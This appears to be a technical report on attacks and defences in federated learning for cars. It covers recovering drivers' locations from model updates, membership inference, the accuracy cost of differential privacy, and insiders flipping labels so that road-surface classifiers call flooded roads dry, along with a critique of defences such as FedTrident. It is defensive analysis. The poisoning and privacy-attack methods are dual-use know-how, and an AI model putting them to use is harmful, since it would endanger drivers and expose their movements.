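A location is two numbers, latitude and longitude, and a model that takes them as input can easily begin with a linear layer, in which case the division applies almost directly. Bakopoulou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Location Leakage in Federated Signal Maps*, tested this on a model that predicts mobile signal strength from position, which phones train together as their owners move around. Their main dataset came from seven devices on a university campus over four months.

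The attacker again searches for an input that would explain the update, but looks for just one location per round. The search ends at a weighted average of all the places in the batch:

> x = (g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + g_B x_B) / (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)

Here x₁ to x_B are the B locations and gᵢ is the bias gradient that location *i* alone would produce. If these gradients are similar, the result is close to the plain average.

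The average of a person's locations can reveal far more than the average of thousands of photographs, which would be a grey blur, because most people spend most of their time in a few places. The researchers' target contributed about 3,500 measurements a week. When the phone took one training step a week on all of them, the recovered point was on average less than 30 metres from the true average. With hourly rounds, the recovered points clustered around the person's home and workplace. The team scored the attack by how far the recovered points would have to move to match the true ones, so 0 is a perfect match. Hourly rounds scored 5.3, and points picked at random on the campus scored 21.3.

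More local training helped somewhat. With batches of 20 measurements and five passes through each week's data, the score rose to 9.7, but home and work were still visible. The attack also weakens as the model improves, because the gradients shrink. When a phone trained repeatedly on the same week's data, the attack began to fail after about nine rounds.

Another defence worked better. The phone trained on only one point from each cluster of places it had visited, about 0.5% of its measurements. The recovered location was off by about 345 metres on average, and the signal predictions were hardly worse. However, this defence does not guarantee privacy, and an attacker who knows how the phone picks its points might find a way round it.

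The experiment involved phones and mainly one person, so its distances don't transfer directly to cars. A car records mostly while it is moving, and the average position over a 20-kilometre commute may lie in a field the driver never visited. If each training round covered only a few minutes, the averages would trace the route. Pseudonym certificates would be of limited help, because a point outside someone's house can identify the car whichever certificate it used.

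### Finding out whether a record was used

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. It works because a model usually makes smaller errors on examples it has trained on. Suppose the error on one journey record falls from 2.0 to 0.2 over ten rounds, while the error on similar records that nobody trained with falls only to 0.8. The steeper fall suggests some participant holds the first record. *United We Defend* (2026) reports that following a record across rounds in this way works better than examining individual updates.

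*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) points out that other participants can try this as well as the server, since everyone receives the shared model in each round. Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, would not stop them.

The attacker must already have the record, though, and several of the methods reviewed in *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) also need some records known to have been in the training data. The attack reveals little about a street photograph, because the attacker already has the picture. It matters more when a record's presence in the data is itself sensitive. Someone who suspects that a neighbour took a taxi to a certain clinic one morning could test whether that trip is in the taxi firm's data. It is uncertain how well this would work on journeys. The same survey describes one attack that beat an earlier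 one on a standard set of images but did worse on shopping records.

### Differential privacy

Noise can limit all of these leaks. Zhu and colleagues added random noise to gradients in an image-classification task. A small amount lowered the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 73.3%, and the attack still recovered recognisable pictures. Ten times as much stopped the attack but cut accuracy to 45.3%. Such a test covers only the attack tried, and a better one might succeed.

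Differential privacy replaces trial and error with a mathematical limit that applies to every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Fair and Efficient Urban Traffic Optimization* (2025) uses the standard definition for traffic data. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S,

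> Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much including your record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for that limit to fail. If an outcome has a 1% chance without your record, including it can raise that chance to at most about 2.7% when ε is 1, and about 55% when ε is 4. Above about 4.6, the formula allows the chance to reach 100%. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites guidance from the US standards institute NIST for treating an ε of 1 or less as strong privacy.

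Training meets this definition by clipping and adding noise. Clipping limits how much any one record can contribute. For example, if an image's gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, so with a limit of 1.2 the car multiplies it by 1.2/5 to get (0.72, 0.96). Without the limit, a single unusual picture could change the model by any amount, and no fixed quantity of noise would be sure to hide it. Either the car or the server then adds random noise in proportion to the limit. If the car adds it before sending its update, the guarantee also holds against the server, but if the server adds it afterwards, owners still have to trust the server.

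#### One image or one car

A differential privacy guarantee covers one record, so its protection depends on what counts as a record. If the car clips the gradient of each image, the guarantee covers one image. But a car that passes the same house every day may hold dozens of images of it, and the guarantee is weaker for those images together. An ε of 1 for one image allows an ε of up to 10 for ten. To protect everything a car has recorded, the system must treat the car's whole update as one record, clip it, and add noise scaled to the clipping limit.

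Protecting whole cars usually takes more noise, but averaging updates over a large fleet can remove much of it. If each of M cars adds independent noise of the same strength, the noise in the mean update is weaker by a factor of √M. With six cars, it is 41% as strong as in a single update, and with 10,000 it is 1%.

#### The cost in accuracy

Gül and colleagues measured how differential privacy affects driver monitoring, in which a camera inside the car watches for distractions such as texting or drinking. Their model sorts images into ten classes, and each of the six simulated participants held pictures of three to five drivers. Differential privacy lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 80.0%, more than tripling the error rate. It also made training take about 23 times as long, which could be a serious problem for a car's own computer.

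This gave very little formal protection. The researchers set the noise for an ε of 4 in a single round, but every round reveals a little more. Adding up 120 rounds gives a total ε of 480. A more careful method gives about 49, which is still far too high for the limit to mean anything in the 1% example. The guarantee also covers single images rather than drivers, because the method clips each image's gradient. The noise may still hinder real attacks, but the experiments measured the model's accuracy when attackers tampered with updates, not whether anyone could recover a driver's picture.

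The location study found an even larger loss of accuracy. With ε set to 10, the recovered locations were far from the true ones, but the typical error in predicted signal strength rose from about 5 decibels to about 25, which makes the map nearly useless.

Other transport studies report results that look more encouraging, but ε figures are comparable only if they cover the same kind of record and the whole of training. *RoadFed* (2025), a system for detecting dangers on the road, stays below 90% accuracy when ε is under 0.2, and its designers chose 0.8. *Federated Learning-based Semantic Segmentation for Lane and Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports 86.5% accuracy at an ε of 0.1. The ε in *RoadFed* covers a single query, and the driver-monitoring study shows how far such a figure can be from the total.

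### Which privacy promises a carmaker could keep

A carmaker can truthfully promise that recordings stay in the car if its software keeps them there. Promising that nobody can reconstruct them from the updates is a stronger claim. For the road-surface classifier, this is probably true of anyone who only reads the updates, because training uses large batches and many local steps. A carmaker could not safely make the same promise for a small, low-resolution model that sends an update after every image, or for any model that the server's operator could secretly alter.

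Models that learn from coordinates need extra protection before their operators can promise to keep journeys private. Secure aggregation could help by combining many cars' updates before the server can read them. Choosing training points carefully could also help, with little drawback. An operator that advertises differential privacy should state the total ε over all rounds, whether the guarantee covers a single image or all of a car's data, and who adds the noise. These measures don't settle whether an update legally counts as personal data.

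## False labels: teaching a road-surface classifier that wet roads are dry

An insider can do harm by sending a misleading update, without reading anyone else's. The clearest transport example comes from Sheng Liu and Panos Papadimitratos at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, whose road-surface classifier was the source of several figures earlier in this report. They simulated insiders who train the shared model to classify water-covered roads as dry.

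Mistaking a wet road for a dry one matters because grip limits how quickly a car can stop. *A road surface reconstruction dataset for autonomous driving* attributes about 15% of all road crashes to low friction, for instance on wet pavement. Suppose a car can brake at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity on dry asphalt, and at half that rate on a road covered in water. From 80 km/h, it needs about 31 metres to stop on the dry road and 63 metres on the flooded one, so a gap that is safe in the dry could be far too short in the wet.

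### Reading the road from a camera

Cars usually estimate grip from how much their wheels slip when they accelerate or brake. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) points out that this doesn't work while a car is cruising, because the wheels hardly slip. A camera can help because it captures the surface before the tyres reach it.

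Liu and Papadimitratos train models for three tasks. The friction task has the six classes described earlier, from dry to icy. The material task is to distinguish asphalt, concrete, mud and gravel, and the unevenness task has three grades, from smooth to severely uneven.

All the images come from the Road Surface Classification Dataset, which researchers at Tsinghua University collected in Beijing. To make the first version, described in *A road surface image dataset with detailed annotations for driving assistance applications*, Zhao and Wei (2022) mounted a camera on a car's bonnet and took five pictures a second in daylight, at speeds between 20 and 80 km/h. They then cut out patches that showed only road and labelled them by hand. The camera's view reached at most 20 metres ahead on a flat road, which a car at 80 km/h covers in 0.9 seconds.

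The current version has a million patches from about 700 kilometres of road, according to the dataset's page, *Road Surface Classification Dataset*. Combining the three properties gives 27 classes, such as "wet asphalt, smooth". Snow and ice have no material or unevenness label because they hide the surface underneath.

Liu and Papadimitratos simulated 40 cars in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification* (2025), which they believe was the first study of this attack on jointly trained road-surface models. They used 100 cars in *DEFEND* (2025) and in their 2026 study. Thirty of the 100 cars are malicious, so an average round of 20 cars includes six malicious ones. Whether an attacker could control that many cars is a separate question. The malicious cars take part from the beginning, and each has access only to its own images, but they coordinate to teach the model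 the same mistake.

### Why flipping labels is easy

In label flipping, an insider relabels real examples of one class (the source class) as another (the target class). In the friction task, the malicious cars relabel all their "water" images as "dry". In the other two tasks, they relabel gravel as asphalt and severely uneven roads as smooth. All three changes make a road look safer than it is. Relabelling in the opposite direction, such as dry roads as snowy, would mainly slow traffic down.

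The attack is older than federated learning. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) traces it to models trained on pooled data. It also describes an early federated experiment on pictures of clothing, in which 4% of the participants were malicious and recall on the attacked class fell by 10%.

Label flipping takes very little technical skill. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) explains that the attacker doesn't need to know the model's design, how training measures its errors, or what data the other participants hold. Once the attacker has changed the labels, the car's normal training software produces the harmful update. Tampering with the update directly would require choosing new values for millions of parameters, and planting a backdoor would usually require altering the images as well as the labels.

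The server can't detect the false labels directly, because they never leave the car. It could test the shared model on its own labelled road images. Such a test can reveal the damage if someone checks the results for wet roads separately, but it can't identify the car that caused it.

### Source recall and attack success rate

A confusion matrix counts how a model classified a set of test images. Each row is a true class and each column is a predicted class. The following invented example has 100 test images of each of three road conditions, and the attackers have flipped the training label "water" to "dry".

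| True condition | Model says dry | Model says wet | Model says water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 92 | 6 | 2 |
| Wet | 8 | 82 | 10 |
| Water | 35 | 25 | 40 |

Source recall is the share of images in the attacked class that the model still classifies correctly, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The attack success rate is the share of those same 100 images that the model gives the label the attackers wanted, here 35%. The two don't add up to 100% because the model labels the other 25 images "wet", which is also wrong but isn't the mistake the attackers wanted.

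Overall accuracy is the share of all images that the model gets right, which here is (92 + 82 + 40) / 300, or 71.3%. This figure doesn't show that most of the errors involve roads under water.

### What the attack did to undefended models

For ResNet-18 on the friction task, Liu and Papadimitratos report that the attack reduced source recall from 72.28% to 44.88% and raised attack success from 5.84% to 30.85%. The 44.88% and 30.85% are probably a copying error. Both figures, and the same accuracy of 72.83%, appear for DeiT-Tiny on the material task, which they fit better. Nearly all the other friction results are multiples of 0.04%, which implies 2,500 test images of water. No whole number of images out of 2,500 gives 30.85%, but 1,157 out of 3,750 gravel images does.

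Results for other models are therefore a more reliable guide. The table shows each measure without and with the attack, for a server that simply averages the updates.

| Model and task | Source recall | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1, friction | 75.68% → 38.12% | 3.40% → 32.96% | 86.08% → 80.48% |
| DeiT-Tiny, friction | 77.32% → 25.52% | 3.44% → 48.40% | 86.54% → 77.89% |
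| ResNet-34, friction | 72.12% → 14.92% | 4.84% → 56.96% | 85.74% → 76.49% |
| EfficientNet-B1, material | 79.25% → 51.17% | 4.75% → 25.20% | 80.15% → 74.63% |
| EfficientNet-B1, unevenness | 80.53% → 39.42% | 8.08% → 29.42% | 74.48% → 65.48% |

The attack raised the number of water images that EfficientNet-B1 classified as dry from 85 to 824 out of 2,500. Under attack, ResNet-34 classified more than half of them as dry. These models already misclassified roughly a quarter of the images of roads under water without an attack, so the attack made an existing weakness much worse.

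Across six models and three tasks, Liu and Papadimitratos found that source recall fell by an average of 42.95 percentage points and attack success rose by 35.69, while accuracy fell by only 9.57. Another of these 18 results looks copied, because the figures for ResNet-18 on unevenness match those from the earlier study with 40 cars. Without the two doubtful results, the average fall in recall is larger, at 45.3 points, so the apparent errors don't exaggerate the attack's effect.

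#### Why accuracy hides the damage

Accuracy falls so little because the attacked class, water, makes up only 17% of the friction images. Losing 37.56 points of recall on that class should lower EfficientNet-B1's accuracy by about 6.5 points. The actual drop was 5.6 points because the model did slightly better on the other classes.

An attack on a rarer class has less effect on overall accuracy. In another experiment, one model chose among all 27 combined classes while the insiders relabelled wet mud as smooth, dry asphalt. ResNet-18's recall on wet mud fell from 73.17% to 42.00%, but its accuracy fell only from 60.64% to 59.49%. A carmaker that checked only accuracy could easily mistake that drop for ordinary variation between training runs.

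#### How firm the numbers are

The size of the effect depends on the set-up. In the study with 40 cars, the share of malicious cars was also 30%, but average source recall fell by only about 23 points in each task. For ResNet-18 on friction, it fell from 76.74% to 50.77%. Each car held two and a half times as many images, and the server weighted updates by the amount of data instead of equally, but the experiments don't show whether either difference explains the smaller fall.

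The earlier study's attack success rates are harder to use because several of them add up to more than 100% with source recall, which is impossible under the definitions above. However, Liu and Papadimitratos ran each of those experiments four times and averaged the results. In the studies with 100 cars, most percentages correspond to whole numbers of test images, which suggests that each experiment was run only once. Small differences between models in those studies may therefore be due to chance.

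That also makes it hard to tell which models are most vulnerable. Average recall fell most for DenseNet-121, by about 50 points, and ResNet-34, the largest of the six models, by about 48. MobileNet-V3 lost 47 points and DeiT-Tiny 45. These results don't clearly support Liu and Papadimitratos's suggestion that lightweight models such as MobileNet-V3 and DeiT-Tiny are more susceptible because they have less spare capacity.

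### How six cars can outweigh fourteen

In an average round, six malicious cars train alongside 14 honest ones. The malicious minority has so much influence because training responds to errors, and the errors differ greatly between the two groups.

Suppose the shared model gives a picture of a road under water a 90% probability of being "water". The study measures errors with the standard cross-entropy formula, under which the push on the model's score for "water" equals the gap between the label and the current probability. An honest car's label is 1, so it pushes the score up by 0.1, while an insider's label is 0, so it pushes the score down by 0.9. If every car has one such picture, the 14 honest cars push the score up by 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 in total, and the 6 insiders push it down by 6 × 0.9 = 5.4.

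The probability therefore falls until the two sides balance, which happens at 70%:

> 14 × 0.3 = 6 × 0.7 = 4.2

At 70%, the model still classifies this picture correctly. Pictures that are harder to classify are at greater risk. If honest training would have given another picture 50% for water, 30% for dry and 20% for wet, the insiders' labels move three tenths of that 50%, or 15 points, from water to dry. That leaves 35% for water and 45% for dry, so the model classifies the road as dry.

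This calculation assumes that every car has the same number of water pictures. With uneven data, the insiders chosen in a round may happen to hold most of them, and the model can then learn to label even clear pictures of water "dry". The experiments fit this explanation. When every car's data had the same mix, the attack on EfficientNet-B1 succeeded for 18.52% of water images and source recall was 60.32%. At the study's default level of unevenness, attack success rose to 32.96% and source recall fell to 38.12%.

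### A score weighted for safety

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, although calling an icy road dry is far more dangerous than calling a wet road dry. Liu and Papadimitratos therefore propose a second score that penalises some mistakes more than others. They arrange the friction classes from least to most hazardous (dry, wet, water, fresh snow, melted snow, ice) and number them from 1 to 6. An image of class *i* that the model assigns to class *j* gets the weight

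> dᵢⱼ = (e/2)^|i−j|

where e is about 2.718, so each step of distance multiplies the weight by about 1.36. A correct answer has a weight of 1, calling a wet road dry has 1.36, calling a road under water dry has 1.85, and calling an icy road dry has 4.64. The safety-weighted accuracy is then

> number of correct answers / sum of the weights of all answers

In the confusion matrix above, 214 of the model's answers are correct, 49 are wrong by one step and 37 are wrong by two. The score is therefore 214 / (214 + 49 × 1.359 + 37 × 1.847), or 61.3%, while the ordinary accuracy is 71.3%.

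The weight is seriously flawed as a measure of danger because it depends only on the distance between the two classes, not on the direction of the mistake. Calling a dry road icy counts as much as calling an icy road dry. Suppose we reverse the example, so that the model recognises 92 of the 100 roads under water but labels 35 of the 100 dry roads as under water and another 25 as wet. The score is again 61.3%, although the first model would let cars drive too fast through water and the second would mostly make them slow down unnecessarily. Liu and Papadimitratos interpret a lower score as a sign of more dangerous underestimates, but the score doesn't distinguish underestimates from overestimates. A version that gave extra weight only to underestimates would separate the two.

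In practice the score is also little better than accuracy at measuring the attack's effect. It fell by an average of 9.99 points, compared with 9.57 for accuracy, or about 14% and 12% of their starting values. The extra penalty for calling water "dry" is modest, and the average still includes all the images the attack didn't affect. Source recall and attack success for each hazardous class are more informative.

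### From misclassified pictures to crashes

The experiments show that false labels from a minority of participants can greatly change what a shared model learns. They are weaker evidence about how a real fleet would behave, because the researchers simulated the cars, split the data artificially and used images from a single city. The honest participants also had the dataset's carefully made labels, while real cars would depend on drivers or annotation software. Accidental labelling mistakes could weaken the model further and make the attack harder to recognise.

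The test images were also unusually similar to the training images. The dataset's makers chose the test set at random from the same recordings, which contain more than one patch per metre of road, so a model may have trained on a patch showing almost the same piece of road as a test image. *A New Dataset and Framework for Robust Road Surface Classification* (2026) reports that existing classifiers performed significantly worse on new recordings that included night, heavy rain and dust. Nobody has tested how flipped labels affect a model in those conditions.

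None of the three studies connected the classifier to a car's brakes or counted crashes. A car takes many pictures of the same road and could combine the classifier's answers, which would help if the mistakes were random but much less if the poisoned model made the same mistake in every picture of a particular stretch. The driver might slow down anyway, and the car's wheel sensors would detect slipping once it began. How often a false "dry" would lead to a crash depends on how much the car relies on the classifier, and a rise in attack success from 3% to 33% can't be converted into a number of accidents.

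## Finding, excluding and undoing poisoned updates

The server can look for poisoned updates by comparing each car's update with the others, even though it can't see that a car has labelled a flooded road "dry". It can then leave suspicious updates out of the average, ban cars that keep sending them, and try to undo those cars' past effects on the model. All of these steps require the server to read each car's update separately, which conflicts with encryption that hides individual updates from it.

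### General rules for combining updates

Robust aggregation replaces the plain mean with a rule meant to limit the influence of a dishonest minority. Liu and Papadimitratos tested several such rules, including four well-known ones, on the road-surface classifier.

- Krum adds up how far each update is from its nearest neighbours and adopts the single update with the smallest total.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
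- The median takes the middle value of each parameter.
- FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that point in nearly the same direction, on the theory that colluding attackers resemble each other more than honest cars do.

Suppose five cars each send a change for one parameter. Three cars from a dry region send +0.01, +0.02 and +0.03, a car that has spent the month in snow sends +0.40, and an insider's car sends −2.00. The mean is −0.308, so the insider has reversed the direction of the change. The median is +0.02, and it would be the same if the insider had sent −2,000.

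But the median would also be +0.02 if the snow car had sent +0.04 or +40. The mean of the four honest updates is +0.115, mostly because of the snow car, and the median discards nearly all of that car's contribution. Trimming one value from each end also gives +0.02, and Krum would pick the +0.02 update. All three rules stop the attacker but also keep the fleet from learning what the snow car has learned.

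*Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that detect attacks on computer networks. Minority data lost its influence under the median even though every participant held the same mix of data, and differing mixes would probably make this worse. The study used only one dataset. It also added noise for privacy, so the median may not be the only cause.

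The rules mostly don't stop label flipping. If they did, they might be worth using despite this drawback. The table averages the published results for three models (ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B1 and DeiT-Tiny) on the three road-surface tasks, with 30 of the 100 cars malicious.

| Rule | Source recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no attack | 77.2% | 5.5% |
| Plain mean | 39.6% | 37.5% |
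| Krum | 35.3% | 34.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 39.9% | 34.4% |
| Median | 48.1% | 28.2% |
| FoolsGold | 51.8% | 21.7% |

*Fairis* (2026), which deals with a different attack, points out that Krum, the trimmed mean and the median all assume that malicious updates are outliers. An update trained on flipped labels may not be an outlier, because its size is ordinary and five other cars send similar updates in an average round.

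Six such cars among 20 can shift the median by three places in the ranking of honest values. The median of the 14 honest values lies between the 7th and 8th lowest. If the six insiders all send values below the honest ones, the median of all 20 lies between the 4th and 5th lowest honest values. This hardly matters when the honest values are close together, but when the honest cars' data is uneven, the 4th value may be far from the 7th.

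Krum can do worse than no defence. For EfficientNet-B1 on the friction task, source recall was 4.92% with Krum and 38.12% with the plain mean, while the attack success rate was 69.32% with Krum and 32.96% with the plain mean. Liu and Papadimitratos explain that Krum makes one car's model the new shared model. If that car is honest, the other cars' training in that round is wasted. If it is malicious, its poisoned model replaces the shared one.

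### Looking at the two classes involved

Liu and Papadimitratos developed three defences, each building on the previous one: FLARE (2025), DEFEND (2025) and FedTrident (2026). Their FLARE is unrelated to NVIDIA's federated-learning software and a 2022 defence against poisoning, both also called FLARE.

All three concentrate on a small part of the model. A classifier's last layer has one output neuron per class, which computes that class's score. In ResNet-18, each of these neurons has 513 parameters. Updates from honest cars and insiders change the snow and ice neurons in broadly similar ways, but they conflict on the neurons for "water" and "dry". Ordinary differences between cars can easily hide this conflict when all 11 million parameters are compared. It is clearer in the 1,026 parameters of those two neurons.

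FLARE adds up the size of all cars' changes to each output neuron and takes the two neurons with the largest totals as the source and target classes. It then excludes updates from cars whose changes to those two neurons are outliers. The server bans a car once its updates have been excluded a set number of times.

In its first test, with 40 cars, FLARE recovered little more than a quarter of the source recall lost to the attack. Averaged over three models and three tasks, source recall was 77.1% without an attack, 53.8% with an attack and no defence, and 60.2% with FLARE. Liu and Papadimitratos acknowledged that a "huge gap" remained, and suggested also repairing the damage that poisoned updates had already done.

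DEFEND divides the updates into two groups instead of looking for outliers, and replaces the count with a rating that can recover. In Liu and Papadimitratos's tests with 100 cars and the same three models, it reached an average source recall of 79.79% and an attack success rate of 5.22%, slightly better than without an attack.

That conclusion did not hold when the FedTrident study added three models, ResNet-34, MobileNet-V3 and DenseNet-121. DEFEND's average source recall over all six models was 4.75 points below the level without an attack, which means that on the three new models it reached only about 63%, against 75.5% without an attack. FedTrident could also do worse on untested models.

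### How FedTrident works

In each round, the server goes through the following steps.

1. It scores every output neuron by how much the cars changed it and how much they disagreed about the direction.
2. It takes the two neurons with the highest scores and sorts the cars into two groups by their changes to those neurons.
3. It discards the group whose updates are more alike and averages the rest with equal weights.
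4. It can test the new model on labelled images and go back to the old one if the result is much worse.
5. It lowers the rating of each car in the discarded group and raises the others' ratings.
6. It bans any car whose rating reaches zero and subtracts that car's past contributions from the model.

#### Scoring the neurons

Let Δₖ be car *k*'s change to one neuron, written as a list of 513 numbers, and let μ be the mean of these changes over all M cars in the round. The cosine between Δₖ and μ is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The disagreement I and the score S are

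> I = 1 − [cos(Δ₁, μ) + … + cos(Δₘ, μ)] / M
>
> S = (‖Δ₁‖ + … + ‖Δₘ‖) × (1 + I)

where ‖Δₖ‖ is the size of car *k*'s change.

Suppose four cars all change the "ice" neuron by 1.2 in the same direction, perhaps because the model is still learning to recognise ice. The sizes add up to 4.8 and the disagreement is 0, so the score is 4.8. The cars also change the "water" neuron by 1 each, but one moves it in the opposite direction to the other three. The sizes add up to 4, and the cosines are 1, 1, 1 and −1, which average 0.5. The disagreement is therefore 0.5 and the score is 4 × 1.5 = 6. FedTrident ranks "water" first, whereas FLARE and DEFEND would rank "ice" above it because they use size alone.

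#### Sorting the cars

The server sorts the cars with a Gaussian mixture model, which assumes the updates form two overlapping clusters and estimates how likely each update is to belong to either. The server then discards the denser cluster, because the insiders all train towards the same false answer and their updates should resemble each other more than honest ones do.

Under FedTrident, a car is suspicious if it is too similar to some of the others, whereas with the median it is suspicious if it differs from the rest. The car that is alone in the snow is therefore less likely to be flagged under FedTrident, at least if the other cars aren't too much alike.

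#### Rating and banning

Every car starts with a rating of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. It gains 0.05 each time its update is in the accepted group. It loses 0.15 the first time its update is in the discarded group, 0.30 the second time in a row and 0.45 the third. Three discarded updates in a row therefore take off 0.90, enough to ban a new car. DEFEND takes off 0.20 each time, so it bans a new car after four.

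A car takes part in about one round in five, so an insider that the server catches every time stays for about 15 of the 60 rounds. That leaves the honest cars about 45 rounds to repair the model through ordinary training. The experiments don't cover a car that malware takes over later. Such a car could have a rating of 1.00 by then, and the server would have to flag it four times in a row, which would take about 20 rounds, to ban it. If the takeover happened near the end, there would be little time left to repair the model.

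To keep ratings, the server must recognise a car from one round to the next, but vehicle credentials are designed to make this difficult. Liu and Papadimitratos let the server link a car's rounds within one training process but not across processes.

#### Subtracting past contributions

The server keeps a running total of the updates it has accepted from each car. When it bans a car, it divides that car's total by the average number of updates accepted per round, over the rounds the total covers, and subtracts the result from the model.

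Suppose a car got past the filter twice, with changes of −0.20 and −0.10 to one parameter, and the server accepted 15 updates each time. The car has moved the parameter by −0.30/15 = −0.02. To undo this, the server adds 0.02.

Each car's running total is as large as the model. For ResNet-18, the totals come to about 4.3 GB for 100 cars and 4.3 TB for 100,000.

### Results

Over six models and three tasks, FedTrident averaged a source recall of 81.14% and an attack success rate of 3.44%, compared with 76.34% and 5.23% without an attack. Overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 79.08% compared with 80.30% without an attack. This is not surprising, because banning 30 malicious cars also removes their correctly labelled pictures.

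Liu and Papadimitratos tested the contribution of each part on three of the models.

| Parts in use | Source recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering updates only | 68.5% | 10.4% |
| Filtering and banning | 79.8% | 5.8% |
| Filtering, banning and subtracting | 84.6% | 3.1% |

Banning adds 11.26 points of source recall, and subtracting adds another 4.78. Banning probably helps so much because the filter makes mistakes. Without bans, the filter has to catch each insider again in every round, and any update it misses goes into the model. A ban excludes an insider from later rounds once the filter has caught it often enough for its rating to fall.

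FedTrident also kept the attack success rate low as the share of malicious cars rose from 0% to 40%. Against DeiT-Tiny on the friction task, the rate stayed between 1.00% and 5.60% with FedTrident, but reached 35.24% with FLARE and 47.08% with no defence. The results for the other two tasks were similar, with a maximum of 7.78% for FedTrident.

In another test, the insiders changed their target class partway through training. FedTrident still kept source recall between 79% and 84% and attack success below 5%, while DEFEND's source recall was between 63% and 75%. FedTrident identifies the two classes again in every round, so it soon adjusts to a new target. The test doesn't cover attackers who know how the filter works and adapt their updates to avoid it.

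On the hardest task, which had 27 classes, FedTrident's average source recall was 74.39% and its attack success rate was 0.61%, close to the 75.28% and 0.28% measured without an attack.

### How can a defended model beat an unattacked one?

The model's source recall is nearly 5 points higher than that of a model trained on 100 honest cars. With perfect detection, the server would train on only the 70 honest cars, so one would expect the model to do about as well or slightly worse.

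Chance may explain part of this, since most of the experiments seem to have been run only once. For DeiT-Tiny on the friction task, the attack success rate with no malicious cars and no defence is 3.44% in the main comparison but 8.20% in the test that varies the share of malicious cars. If both figures are right, two runs of the same set-up can differ by nearly 5 points. But an average over 18 combinations of model and task varies much less, so there is probably another reason too.

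One possibility is the test of each new model in step 4. The server rejects a round if source recall falls by more than 10 points or attack success rises by more than 10, the same two measures Liu and Papadimitratos use to compare the defences. Any training run has bad rounds, but only the defended run can discard them. A fair comparison would apply the same test to the run without an attack. Liu and Papadimitratos call this step optional and say that FedTrident works without it, but they give no results with it switched off.

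Subtracting the insiders' updates may matter more than filtering and banning. On the three models in the table above, source recall was 77.2% without an attack. Filtering and banning bring it to 79.8%, and about two thirds of the total gain over the unattacked model appears only when the server starts subtracting. The insiders' updates trained the model to predict "water" less often. Subtracting them has the opposite effect, so if the server subtracts too much, the model will predict "water" too often.

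The results for ResNet-18 on the friction task fit this explanation. Source recall, the share of water images the model recognises, is 72.28% without an attack and 88.04% with FedTrident, but overall accuracy is almost unchanged, at 85.26% and 85.16%. Recall on the other five classes combined must therefore be lower with FedTrident. Calculated from the number of test images in each class, it falls from 88.0% to 84.6%.

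This may be a good trade for a driver if the new mistakes are wet roads that the model now classifies as flooded. But it means that FedTrident's model differs from the one honest training would have produced, so a higher source recall than without an attack is not in itself a sign of a better defence.

### What happens to honest cars

FedTrident sorts the cars into two groups in every round, even if none of them is malicious. This does little harm in the first rounds of the experiment, because when 20 cars are drawn from 100, of which 30 are malicious, the chance of drawing only honest cars is less than 1 in 3,000. But as the server bans malicious cars, rounds with only honest cars soon occur. The server still finds the two neurons with the highest scores, divides the honest cars into two groups, discards one group and lowers its members' ratings.

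Liu and Papadimitratos recognized this problem in the FLARE study, where they chose a method that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance because some rounds might contain no poisoned updates. DEFEND and FedTrident no longer include this safeguard.

For a rough estimate, suppose that all the insiders are gone and that the split puts 6 of the 20 honest cars in the discarded group at random. Each car then has a 30% chance of being flagged each time it takes part. Over 12 turns, the average in the experiment, it has about a 19% chance of being flagged three times in a row, which is usually enough for a ban.

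Real mistakes would recur for the same cars. A rating protects a car from an occasional wrong flag, because three good turns make up for one flag. It offers little protection to a car whose data is unusual, because that data will be just as unusual the next time, and the server would treat three repetitions of the same mistake as three pieces of evidence.

Honest cars that share a region may be the most likely to be excluded by mistake. If a snowstorm hits one valley, the cars there will train on similar pictures and send similar updates, and FedTrident discards the group whose updates are most alike. The experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem because the simulated cars did not share regions. The experiments also covered only the default level of unevenness in the data and more even levels, which make honest cars easier to tell from insiders.

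Liu and Papadimitratos don't report how many honest cars FedTrident banned. Their test with no malicious cars could have shown this directly, but they give only the attack success rate. The small loss of accuracy suggests that wrongful bans did little damage to the simulated model. But all the pictures came from one collection, so the remaining cars would have held similar ones. In a real fleet, the banned cars might be the only ones that had driven on ice, and the model would then lose their data on icy roads.

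A mistaken ban also harms the participant. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) calls mistaking honest participants for malicious ones a common risk when data is uneven, and lists damaged reputations, lost payments and exclusion from later projects among the consequences. For a car owner, the main consequence may be that the shared model no longer learns from the roads where they drive. The problem is worse with only a handful of organisations, since splitting five of them into two groups and discarding one group excludes at least one organisation in every round.

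*FedPCA* (2025) instead allows for honest participants with rare data. It sorts participants into those with common data, those with rare data and those with wrong labels, using the model's error on each participant's data and a measure of how varied that data is. Rare data has a high error but little variety, while wrongly labelled data has a higher error than its variety would suggest. The method suits careless labelling better than deliberate attacks, because participants send these figures to the server and an insider could send false ones. It also always forms three groups, so it may find a mislabelled group where none exists.

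The simplest improvement to FedTrident would be to check, before discarding any updates, whether two groups describe them better than one. A carmaker could also respond to a low rating by inspecting the car's software instead of automatically banning the car.

### Where the server would get its test images

To measure source recall, the server needs labelled pictures of the attacked class. It can't rely on the cars to measure recall on their own pictures, since some may report false results.

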